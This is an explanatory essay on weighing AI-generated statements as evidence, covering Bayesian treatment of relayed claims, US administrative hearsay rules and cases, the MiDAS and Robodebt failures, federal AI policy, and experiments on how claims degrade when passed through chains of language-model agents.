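Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Reed removed the valve, and the plumber then testifies that Reed did. Assume the plumber is wrong about such things 5 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. He would accuse Reed with 95 percent probability if Reed removed the valve and 5 percent probability if Reed did not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 95 divided by 5, or 19.

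Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 9, or a probability of about 68 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent many people would expect, because the claim was unlikely at the start. In 1,000 similar cases, 100 tenants would have removed the valve, and the plumber would accuse 95 of them. He would also wrongly accuse 45 of the 900 who had not. Of the 140 accused tenants, 95, or about 68 percent, would be responsible.

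Now suppose the claim reaches the judge through five hops, counting the plumber's own report as the first. The plumber tells the AI phone system, whose summary passes through several other systems before it reaches the landlord's claim. At each hop there is a 5 percent chance that yes becomes no or no becomes yes. If *e* is the error rate per hop and *n* is the number of hops, the probability that the claim arrives right is

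(1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*n*) / 2

With these figures, the chance that the final version matches the original after five hops is (1 + 0.9^5) / 2, or about 80 percent. This is slightly higher than the 77 percent chance that no hop makes an error, because two errors cancel out. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.9 and the judge's probability to about 30 percent. The early hops lower that probability most. The second reduces it from 68 to 51 percent, while the fifth reduces it only from 35 to 30.

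Excluding a claim means treating its likelihood ratio as 1, which leaves the probability that Reed was responsible at 10 percent. Even after five hops, the claim makes Reed's responsibility three times as likely as before. If nothing better is available, a judge who excludes it loses information.

How much a second report helps depends on whether it is independent of the first. If a neighbor with the same error rate independently reports seeing Reed remove the valve, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 361 and the probability rises to about 98 percent. If she is only repeating, faithfully, what the plumber told her, the probability stays at 68 percent. When the judge cannot tell which happened, the probability falls between these figures. It is about 93 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that she copied the plumber, and about 80 percent if there is a 50 percent chance.

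| What the judge has | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Reed removed the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she excluded the claim | 1 | 10% |
| One report after five hops | 3.9 | 30% |
| Two independent reports, each after five hops | 15 | 63% |
| One direct report | 19 | 68% |
| Two direct reports, one copied from the other | 19 | 68% |
| Two direct reports, with an even chance of copying | 35 | 80% |
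| Two independent direct reports | 361 | 98% |

Two independent claims, each relayed five times, are worth slightly less than one direct report. Spending an hour finding the plumber may therefore be better than collecting more summaries.

### Letting the stakes set the threshold

Deciding what to do requires a threshold as well as a probability. In an ordinary civil case, the judge asks whether the claim is more likely than not to be true, which treats a mistake in either direction as equally bad. The landlord would win on the plumber's direct report, at 68 percent, but not on the same claim after five hops.

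The letting agency may have to make a different decision, such as whether to refuse ever to rent to Reed again. Wrongly refusing him could leave him struggling to find a home, while wrongly accepting him risks another damaged floor. If *A* is the cost of wrongly acting and *H* is the cost of wrongly holding back, the agency should act only if the probability is above

*A* / (*A* + *H*)

If wrongly refusing Reed is nine times as bad as wrongly renting to him, the threshold is 90 percent. The only situation in the table that reaches it is the one with two independent direct reports.

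The same formula can justify acting on very weak claims. If the summary instead reported a smell of gas, the agency would lose little by sending an engineer for nothing and might lose a building by doing nothing. If missing a leak is 99 times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold for acting is 1 percent, and the agency should not wait for a better witness. A rule that excluded all relayed claims would be dangerous here, but a rule that admitted them all would have to adjust the threshold to protect Reed.

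The agency can also postpone a decision about future rentals while it checks the claim. A phone call to the plumber takes almost no effort and could raise the probability from 68 percent to above 90 percent, or lower it to well below 68 percent.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the source errs equally often in both directions, but many systems do not. Suppose an AI system blames the tenant in 95 percent of cases where he is responsible, but also in 20 percent of cases where he is not. Its likelihood ratio is 4.75, a quarter of the plumber's, so its report would raise the probability that the tenant is responsible from 10 percent to only about 35 percent. The agency needs to know how often the system blames innocent tenants, which can't be determined from an overall accuracy figure alone.

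Independence is at least as doubtful. Besides sharing training text, two AI systems may have read the same summary, and two products from different companies may run on the same model. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then overstate the strength of the evidence. The 10 percent starting point can also lead to counting the same evidence twice, if the judge chose it partly because the landlord had already told her what the plumber said.

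The hops in the example are also simpler than real ones. A yes-or-no claim can only stay the same or flip, but an agent relaying a longer claim may drop a qualification or add a detail. If the claim is a price or a name, a second error will rarely correct the first.

Finally, the error rate is usually unknown. A vendor may have measured 5 percent on clear recordings of routine calls, but the rate may be higher for a plumber phoning from under a sink. If the true rate were 15 percent in both directions, one direct report would raise the probability to 39 percent instead of 68, and two independent ones would raise it to 78 instead of 98. The agency could then no longer justify refusing Reed. It can repeat the calculation with the highest error rate it considers plausible, and if the decision changes, it should get the recording before it acts.

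## Using AI statements as evidence in government agencies

People are more likely to face an AI's statement about them in a government agency than in a courtroom. *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings* (Wang and Cheng, 2026) notes that the US Social Security Administration alone issues over 500,000 hearing and appeal decisions a year, whereas only 1,879 federal criminal cases went to trial in 2018. Agencies also pose a harder problem than courts, because they usually admit hearsay and let the adjudicator decide how much weight to give it.

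Wang and Cheng give the example of a nurse who may lose her license because a coworker, who is unavailable to testify, wrote in an email that she smelled of alcohol at work. A judge in Tennessee would exclude the email as hearsay, while one in Florida would admit it. But under Florida law, hearsay cannot support a finding by itself unless a civil court would admit it, so the licensing board would need more than the email. In an agency like Florida's, the nurse gains little by objecting to the email. She has to rely on the rules about what can support a decision and on her right to answer the accusation.

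### What federal law requires

The main federal provision is section 556 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs formal agency hearings. Under subsection (d), an agency may receive "any oral or documentary evidence" but must have a policy of excluding irrelevant, immaterial and unduly repetitious evidence. It may not issue an order without "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". The side asking for the order normally has the burden of proof. Each party may offer rebuttal evidence and conduct any cross-examination needed for a full and true disclosure of the facts. In claims for money or benefits, the agency may take evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

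Subsection (e) limits the agency to the hearing record, which the parties can obtain. An adjudicator who privately asks a chatbot about a claimant and relies on the answer goes outside that record. The agency can also accept a fact without evidence, which is called official notice, but it must give a party who asks in time a chance to show that the fact is wrong. A language model can introduce such facts without anyone noticing. For example, its answer may depend on a generalization from its training text that people with a particular illness usually return to work.

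If the losing party goes to court, the judge normally asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. The Supreme Court has defined this as "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support a conclusion. The test is undemanding, because a judge can uphold a finding she would not have made herself. The agency's adjudicator, by contrast, must decide which side has the stronger evidence. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that section 556(d) requires agencies to find facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact must be more likely true than not.

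### Pedro Perales and the absent doctors

Pedro Perales, a truck driver in San Antonio, hurt his back lifting an object at work in 1965. A surgeon operated but found no protruding disc. Perales still complained of pain. His own doctor, Max Morales, had seen him more than 30 times and concluded that he was permanently disabled. The agency handling his claim for disability benefits sent him to other doctors. An orthopedic surgeon described him as a "big physical healthy specimen" who was deliberately limiting his movements, and a specialist who tested his muscles thought he was not making a full effort.

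Perales and Morales testified at the hearing, but the doctors whose reports contradicted them did not. A medical adviser who had never examined Perales testified that the reports, taken together, indicated a mild back problem. The hearing examiner denied Perales benefits. An appeals court held that the reports were admissible but not substantial evidence, because Perales had objected to them and live witnesses had contradicted them.

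In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a report by a licensed physician who has examined the claimant can be substantial evidence, even if it is hearsay and live testimony contradicts it, when the claimant has not used his right to subpoena the physician. Perales's lawyer had not requested a subpoena for either hearing. The Court gave nine reasons for trusting the reports, including the doctors' independence and the thoroughness of their examinations. It did not decide whether Perales was disabled.

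Justice Douglas, dissenting, considered cross-examination of the doctors essential and would not have let hearsay alone defeat a claim that a testifying doctor supported. The majority disagreed, partly because nobody had accused the doctors in *Perales* of lying. It distinguished an earlier case about people whose welfare payments had stopped, where the dispute could depend on whether someone was telling the truth. The decision therefore gives less support to an agency that wants to prove fraud with written reports than to one weighing medical opinions.

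### The rule that some evidence must be admissible in court

An older rule, from the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Carroll v. Knickerbocker Ice Co.* (1916), would have helped Perales. Myles Carroll, who delivered ice, told his wife, a neighbor and several doctors that a 300-pound block had slipped from his tongs and hit him in a saloon cellar. He died six days later. His helper and two cooks were there but saw no accident, and the doctors found no bruises. New York's compensation commission believed Carroll's account and awarded his widow benefits.

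A statute freed the commission from the ordinary rules of evidence, so it could consider what Carroll had said. But the court held that there must be "a residuum of legal evidence" to support an award, and it dismissed the widow's claim. Judge Seabury dissented, arguing that if the legislature had allowed the commission to hear such evidence, it must have intended the commission to act on it. The residuum rule protects people from decisions based only on rumor, but here it denied a widow compensation when the man who could best explain the injury was dead.

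New York has since abandoned the residuum rule, as its highest court, the Court of Appeals, confirmed in *Eagle v. Paterson* (1982). Other states still have versions of it. California's *Government Code section 11513* allows hearsay to supplement or explain other evidence, but if a party objects in time, hearsay cannot support a finding by itself unless a civil court would admit it. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Hearsay evidence; residuum rule* requires some legally competent evidence for each ultimate finding of fact. WorkCompWriter's *Around the Horn* lists Pennsylvania among the states that follow the rule. The rule's future in Minnesota is doubtful, according to Mitchell Hamline, a law school in the state.

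These rules might not restrict an AI's own conclusions. Where only a person can make a hearsay statement, an agency could argue that an AI's finding is not hearsay and so counts as the additional evidence the rule requires. An AI's conclusion drawn from a doctor's signed report would then need no support, even though the report itself would. Adjudicators should reject this argument, because the conclusion can be no more reliable than the report it came from. New Jersey's rule makes the argument easier to reject, since it requires the competent evidence to be sufficient to "provide assurances of reliability".

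### An AI summary of a disability file

Imagine that Karen Boyd, a hotel cleaner with rheumatoid arthritis, applies for disability benefits. Her file is 1,400 pages long, and the agency's AI system produces a summary that reads, "The file shows no disability. Grip strength is normal and the claimant cooks daily." The grip claim comes from a nurse's note, "Grip strong today," but notes from three later visits record badly swollen hands. The cooking claim comes from a form on which Boyd wrote that she cooks every day "if my sister lifts the pans".

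The table compares the summary with the reports in *Perales*, using the Court's nine reasons.

| Why the Court trusted the reports | The summary of Boyd's file |
|---|---|
| Practicing physicians with no stake in the case had examined Perales | The AI examined nobody. It has no stake, but the agency chose it and wrote its instructions |
| The agency's job was to decide claims, not to oppose them | This may still be true, but an instruction to look for reasons to refuse would undermine it |
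| The reports set out detailed findings from standard examinations and tests | The details are in the underlying notes, and the summary gives no page numbers |
| Specialists in five fields contributed | One system read everything, however many specialists wrote the notes |
| The specialists reached consistent results independently | If the summary agrees with a note it has drawn on, that is not independent support |
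| Perales could have subpoenaed the doctors | Boyd can subpoena the nurse but not the model |
| Courts accepted written medical reports even in formal trials | AI summaries have no comparable history |
| Courts had long relied on such reports in disability cases | The nearest precedent, about a doctor who only read the file, favors Boyd |
| Live medical testimony in over 20,000 hearings a year would have been very expensive | Reading 1,400 pages is expensive too, but checking two sentences is not |

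Mass Legal Services' *Browne V. Richardson* describes the precedent, a federal appeals decision about a doctor who reviewed a claimant's records without examining the claimant and did not testify. The court held that his report could not be substantial evidence by itself, calling it "hearsay based on hearsay". The same court later gave some such reports more weight, depending on the circumstances. But a reviewing doctor has medical training and a license he could lose, and the claimant can ask him why he ignored certain visits, whereas an AI summary has no author who can answer that question.

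The Court in *Perales* could reasonably hold Perales's failure to request subpoenas against him, because he knew who had written the reports. Boyd has no comparable witness to call, since even the system's engineers probably could not tell her why it left out the word "today". *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare*, a 1979 appeals case, held that an agency violated due process by relying heavily on a doctor's report that the claimant had no opportunity to rebut. An agency that relied on an AI summary without showing it to Boyd would make the same mistake.

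The agency can avoid most of these problems by using the summary only to find evidence. If a doctor who examined Boyd reported that she could work, the adjudicator can read the report and cite it, as *Perales* allows. If the adjudicator reads the later notes and finds that no report supports the summary's sentence about her grip, the decision should not rely on that sentence.

Boyd could lose even without the summary, because a claimant generally has to prove that she is disabled. An unsupported inference can do more harm when the agency has the burden of proof, such as when it accuses someone of fraud or demands money back.

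### MiDAS and Robodebt

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to detect fraud. The system looked for differences between what people reported when they claimed benefits and what employers reported about them. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), when it allowed part of their lawsuit to proceed. By that account, the system sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, so that she appeared to have earned money in weeks when she had no job. It then sent her multiple-choice questions about whether she had intentionally given false information, often through an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency could then demand repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times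 that amount.

Fraud requires intent, which the agency should have had to prove, but it treated a discrepancy and an unanswered message as proof. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years and concluded that 85 percent of the 40,195 made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the two rates do not measure how much difference staff involvement made. But it clearly did not make the findings reliable. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million.

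Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019, in a program known as Robodebt. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks. The government divided their annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported.

For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose his job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the second half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing.

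The government asked people to explain such discrepancies, which could mean finding payslips that were several years old. If they did not, it could calculate a debt from the average. But the law required the government to have evidence of a debt. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that averaged income was not enough. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government gave up the debts and paid A$112 million under that settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

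In 2023, a royal commission on Robodebt found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had also ruled against averaging in individual cases. The government did not challenge those rulings, but it continued the program and the rulings were not published, so the right to appeal helped only the people who used it.

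Officials using MiDAS and Robodebt treated an inference about what had probably happened as evidence that it had, and then left people to disprove it. Neither system was a language model, and anyone who knew Robodebt's simple averaging formula could show its error with a calculator. It would be at least as easy to treat an inference as evidence with a language model, which can turn it into a sentence such as "The claimant failed to report income." A reader might think a person had established that, and there may be no formula to check.

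### How agencies use AI now

Some agencies already use language models to summarize individual cases. Britain's Home Office tested one on transcripts of asylum interviews and reported in 2025 that the model saved about 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9 percent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

The US Social Security Administration has a tool called IMAGEN for analyzing medical evidence. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a roughly $2 million project to improve this tool and other systems. The agency plans to flag potential problems in the reasons staff give for decisions and to provide adjudicators with "real-time feedback and decision support".

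The records the agency receives may also be partly AI-written, as Luis Ruiz's medical note was. In April 2026 the National Academies held a workshop on how Social Security might identify such material and take it into account. If an AI scribe drafted some of the notes in Boyd's file, the summary may repeat the scribe's errors and add its own.

The main federal policy is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for them, including decisions about benefits, detection of benefit fraud, and translation that directly informs a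 decision.

For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to comply and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and small pilot programs are exempt.

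Much depends on what counts as a principal basis. An adjudicator could sincerely believe she had decided Boyd's claim herself after reading only the summary and a few pages it led her to. OMB recognizes that AI can be part of a decision process without being high-impact, and agencies have used this latitude. National Law Review reports that the Environmental Protection Agency does not classify its pilot for summarizing public comments and drafting responses as high-impact. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a September 2026 order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but existing legal definitions have not changed. In hiring, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls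 outside the stricter high-impact category.

OMB's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would not have counted as AI. An American agency could run the same calculation without meeting any of these requirements, and claimants would have to rely on section 556 and their right to due process.

The memorandum still appears to be in force. OMB treated it as current in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), a memorandum about the language models that agencies buy. In early December 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* still cited the earlier memorandum as the basis for the agency's AI strategy.

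Rulings on agency decisions that relied on AI summaries are hard to find. The closest may be *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which a work permit applicant objected to immigration officials' use of software called Chinook. Canada's Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that an officer had made the decision and that the question was whether it was reasonable on the record. This approach is sensible in that a well-supported refusal does not become wrong because software helped prepare the file. But a court that looks only at the final reasons may not discover that an officer missed important evidence because a summary left it out.

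Nobody can investigate that later unless the agency keeps the summary. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists reliance in decision-making as one sign that AI material is a federal record, which an agency cannot simply delete. A log of prompts and answers that an employee keeps only to refresh her memory is probably a personal file. Boyd's adjudicator might consider the summary a personal file too because she sees it as a reading aid, even though it determined which pages she read.

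### Steps before relying on an AI statement

Wang and Cheng argue that screening evidence makes little sense when the same judge decides what to admit and what it proves, since she has already seen it. They would give judges guidance on how to weigh evidence and when it is sufficient. For an AI statement such as the one about Boyd, an adjudicator could follow these steps:

1. Establish who has to prove the fact. If the agency does, neither an AI's inference nor a person's failure to reply can take the place of evidence.
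2. Separate what people reported from what the AI concluded. "Grip strength is normal" rests on a nurse's observation, but "The file shows no disability" is the AI's own judgment.
3. Open the source of every reported fact that could affect the decision, and read enough of it to catch a word like "today" or a condition like the sister's help.
4. Search the rest of the file for evidence that points the other way. Checking the summary's sources would not reveal the three later visits, because the summary never mentioned them.
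5. Find out who wrote each important source, whether they examined the claimant and whether an AI drafted the text.
6. Put the summary and the instructions behind it into the record, and give the claimant a copy with enough time to respond. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) notes that private parties often need government records to participate meaningfully in a proceeding.
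7. Make sure that the claimant can question someone about the evidence. This will usually be the person who wrote the underlying report, and it should also include an official who can explain how the agency used the AI.
8. Write the reasons from the underlying evidence, then check whether they would still justify the decision if the summary were deleted. If they would not, order a new medical examination or obtain other evidence. Rely on the AI's own conclusion only if tests show that the system is accurate on files like this one and the claimant has had a chance to challenge them.

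## How claims change as AI agents pass them on

An adjudicator who doubts the summary of Karen Boyd's disability file can check the file, but an AI agent in the middle of a chain often cannot check the original source. One agent reads the source, a second summarizes what the first wrote, and a third acts on the summary. Unless the system is designed differently, each later agent receives only the previous agent's message.

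Suppose a hospital kitchen uses three agents to manage its supplies. A supplier emails, "A customer thinks batch 114 of our almond butter may contain peanut. We are testing it and will have results on Friday." The first agent, which reads email, writes, "Supplier is investigating peanut in almond butter batch 114." The second, which keeps the stock records, writes, "Almond butter batch 114 contains peanut." The third withdraws the jars and cancels the supplier's contract on the grounds that it delivered contaminated food.

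The report, even if weak, was reason enough to withdraw the jars but not to cancel the contract. The third agent had no way to know this, because neither the customer's "thinks" nor any mention of the pending test had reached it. Researchers study such changes by passing a text through a chain of models, as in the children's game of telephone, and comparing the final version with the original.

### What disappears first

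In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries through 100 separate chains of 100 agents. Each agent was a fresh session of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers asked every agent to share "the important parts of this information" with the next one, and tracked 26 details from the article along each chain.

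On average, 8.8 of the details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, and few details were lost after that. The final texts were about 50 words long. The city's name survived in every chain, but quotations and hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", typically disappeared within one to three hops. Even the kitchen's short chain would be long enough to lose a hedge like that.

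A second experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain. On a 10-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 hops all of them were close to 4.4. The tentative texts had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so. Relaying a claim can therefore lower its confidence as well as raise it, and can leave the reader with little idea of how sure the original writer was.

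The last hop can matter more than all the others. When the researchers started with an anxious social media post, 96 percent of the texts still read as anxious after 100 hops. Then they asked one more agent to share each text with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27 percent. Most of the rest sounded hopeful.

In each of several follow-up experiments, about 200 people read either an original text or a relayed one. Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed version. Only 1 percent of those who read the relayed version could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan. They did notice that the relayed article was thin, and rated it less informative.

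Readers of the sweetener texts, however, found the relayed versions more credible, more trustworthy and more appropriately confident than the originals, whether the original was tentative or assertive. The two results suggest that readers cannot rely on a text's tone to warn them that it has lost facts. They do not prove that people trust an account more as it loses facts, because they come from different texts. Justin Sevier's participants trusted a report of a theft less with each person who had repeated it, but they could see how many people had done so, whereas a polished final text does not show how many agents have rewritten it.

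Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model, and they asked each agent to share the important parts, which also encouraged it to leave things out. Their experiment therefore measures how much a chain loses when every agent selects what to pass on, which may be far more than it loses when every agent copies what it received.

### Instructions, models and formats

A single phrase in the instructions can change the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of simulations that use AI agents to imitate human societies, repeated an earlier experiment in which a chain of 15 agents passed on short texts. The original instructions had asked the agents to relay each message "as accurately as possible". The researchers ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it and 100 with instructions to be as inaccurate as possible.

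Without the phrase, the texts drifted from their original meaning significantly faster. Their drift did not differ significantly from that of the chains told to be inaccurate, but a larger experiment might have found a difference, since the *p*-value was 0.079, not far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also several years old. But whoever set up the kitchen's agents could easily have left out any mention of accuracy, and adding one would take little effort.

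*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used translation to study the same problem. In each round, a model translated an English text into another language and back, and the researchers ran 100 rounds on book summaries, film scripts and news articles. One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion.

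The researchers broke each output into small factual claims and counted how many the original supported. The supported share fell relatively little in chains that went through French but a great deal in chains that went through Thai, perhaps because the models were trained on less Thai. Adding languages meant more translations per round, and the share fell faster. When two models shared the work and each round passed through both French and Thai, the original supported only about 6 percent of the claims after ten rounds.

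Mixing models had varied effects. A chain that combined Llama and Mistral, two openly available models, did worse than either model alone when it went through French. Through Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Adding Gemma, a slightly larger model, to the French and Thai chain slowed the losses a little. The quality of the individual models seems to have mattered more than their variety.

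Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, helped, as did a stricter prompt that explicitly told the model to preserve the meaning. At temperatures near zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized, presumably because it had reached a wording that translated back to itself. At the highest temperature tested, it kept getting worse. The tests of both precautions used one model and 30 news articles. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than today's leading models, and their error rates should not be applied to current systems.

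A newer experiment suggests that a strong model with clear instructions can relay a message almost perfectly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote work handovers that each contained 12 invented facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and which actions were forbidden. Six agents in turn had to restate the whole handover in one of five formats, including free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and JSON (a common data format) with a fixed set of labels.

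With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six hops in every format. The prose chains with the extra instruction kept 100 percent. In another test, each agent also had to work out which item was most urgent before passing on the handover. The messages became longer, but accuracy barely changed.

A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61 and 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. It lost about 20 percent when it first converted the prose into JSON, but less than 5 percentage points more over the next five hops. In free prose, it lost about 22 points over those five hops. Zeng suggests that the fixed labels gave each fact a stable place in the message. Prose with the extra instruction still finished slightly ahead of JSON because it lost so little at the start.

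The handovers were short and artificial, and the two models differed in more than size. Many real chains also have to compress what they receive. The kitchen's stock system doesn't need the full text of every supplier's email, so someone has to decide what an agent can leave out. The agent should keep the word "may" and the date of a test result.

### Unsupported claims over five hops

The supplier's warning was also unproven when it entered the chain. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens to such claims. They used statements that the compilers of a fact-checking dataset could neither support nor contradict using Wikipedia. They passed each statement through five agents and had each agent write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none of them had anything to verify it against.

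The agents ran on five small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Some chains used one model throughout, while others used all five in a fixed order. The agents passed on plain text in half of the tests and a structured record in the other half. The record included the claim, its source, its history in the chain, any evidence and whether anything supported the claim. An automatic classifier judged whether each output was still equivalent to the original statement.

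| Chain | Equivalent after the first agent | Equivalent after the fifth agent |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain text | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| Five models, plain text | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| One model, with the record | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Five models, with the record | 100% | 95.7% |

The mixed chain started higher only because it always began with Qwen, one of the more faithful models, while the one-model figures are averages across all five models. Its largest fall, from 79 to 42 percent, came at the fourth agent, which ran on Mistral. Because the order never changed, it is unclear whether Mistral relayed the text poorly or received text that was already hard to summarize. By the end, about 21 percent of the mixed chain's outputs contradicted the original statement. On average, unsupported additions made up well over half of an output's content.

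The record made a very large difference, but part of that may be due to its format. It gave each agent a separate field for the claim, which makes it easier to copy the claim than to write a new summary. Zeng found that format alone can change what a weak model preserves. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their record separately, so the benefit of naming a claim's source, for example, is still unknown.

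The agents also damaged some of the records. In the mixed chain, Mistral passed on a complete record only 64.6 percent of the time. The next model scored 99.9 percent, but this score measures its record against the information supplied at that stage. A high score for the last agent therefore does not mean the record came through the whole chain intact.

### Faithful copies of false claims

Cao and Dou measured fidelity, which is how closely the final claim matches the original. They did not check whether the statements were true, so the 97 percent that came through unchanged were still as unproven as when they started. Mohamed and colleagues called their measure factuality, but it also measured fidelity, because they assumed that the original texts were correct.

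Zeng separated the two by planting an error. After the third hop in chains run by the small model, he replaced the name of a task's owner with a plausible wrong name, then let the altered and unaltered versions each continue for three more hops. The agents preserved the wrong name about as well as the right one. The wrong name survived in 83 to 100 percent of the altered chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived in 86 to 100 percent of the unaltered ones.

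They could hardly have done otherwise, because nothing else in the message indicated who the owner was. The error did not detectably spread to the other 11 facts. An error might well spread if later agents used a wrong figure to calculate others, but the experiment did not include such a case.

A little arithmetic shows how far fidelity can help. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is true at its source with probability *t* and arrives unchanged with probability *f*. The probability that the version that arrives is true is

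*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)

If 60 percent of suppliers' contamination reports are right, raising the relay's fidelity from 80 to 97 percent raises the proportion of reports reaching the kitchen that are true only from 56 to 59 percent. Even a perfect relay would raise it only to 60 percent. If only 30 percent of the reports are right, the same improvement in fidelity lowers the proportion from 38 to 31 percent, because garbling sometimes turns a false report into a true one. The kitchen should still want the better relay, since it needs to know what the supplier said, but a high fidelity score is not evidence that batch 114 contains peanut.

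A chain can improve a claim if its agents can see more than the last message. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and let every agent see the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or inaccurate content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but a separate measure of factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed some true statements along with the doubtful ones.

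Outside influence can also fade along a chain. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) reports an experiment in which political campaign material shifted one agent's stance on politicians. Later agents moved back toward the stance they took on the evidence alone, and by the third hop the shift had shrunk by more than half but had not disappeared. The experiment covered only 32 cases on one political topic.

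### When an error becomes an argument

Agents often calculate with a claim or explain it rather than just repeat it, which can make an error harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a report on Boeing. The first agent states the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose 8.3 percent. The third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain problems. The fourth cannot see the company's accounts, so it checks only whether the report is consistent and approves it.

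Researchers planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output across 140 financial questions. GPT-4o, reading without access to the accounts, flagged 72 percent of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51 percent in the last agent's. The share caught by automatic comparison with the correct figures fell from 92 to 67 percent. Such a comparison can't check a sentence about cost pressure if it contains no number to look up.

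In a further experiment, they ran automatic checks after every agent and passed the corrections on. With these checks, 16.2 percent of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4 percent when the only check came at the end. The comparison somewhat favors the early checks, because the final check could flag an error but had no later agent to correct it. The early checks also left gaps in the report, because some agents deleted a wrong figure without inserting the right one. Even so, the falling detection rates are a good reason to check a figure before another agent calculates with it.

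### AI hops and links of hearsay

Rule 805 requires a separate justification for each layer of hearsay because every new speaker brings the same four dangers. The experiments support examining every link more than they support judging a chain by its length. Six hops through DeepSeek lost less than 3 percent of the facts, whereas the small models in Cao and Dou's one-model chains changed about a quarter of the claims at the first hop. The two experiments measured different things, but their results differ enough that the number of hops alone is a poor guide to a chain's reliability.

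Asking what each agent had to do is more useful. Some courts ask a similar question about interpreters before treating them as conduits. An agent that copied a handover under Zeng's instructions might also count as a conduit. An agent that selected the important parts of a news article would not, and neither would one that explained Boeing's costs, because it was making a new claim.

The early links deserve the closest look. In the five-hop calculation about Tom Reed's valve, the second hop reduced the judge's confidence far more than the fifth. The one-model chains with plain text similarly lost 25 percentage points at the first agent and only 12 more over the next four. If the kitchen manager has time to check only one message, it should usually be the first agent's, which can be compared with the supplier's email.

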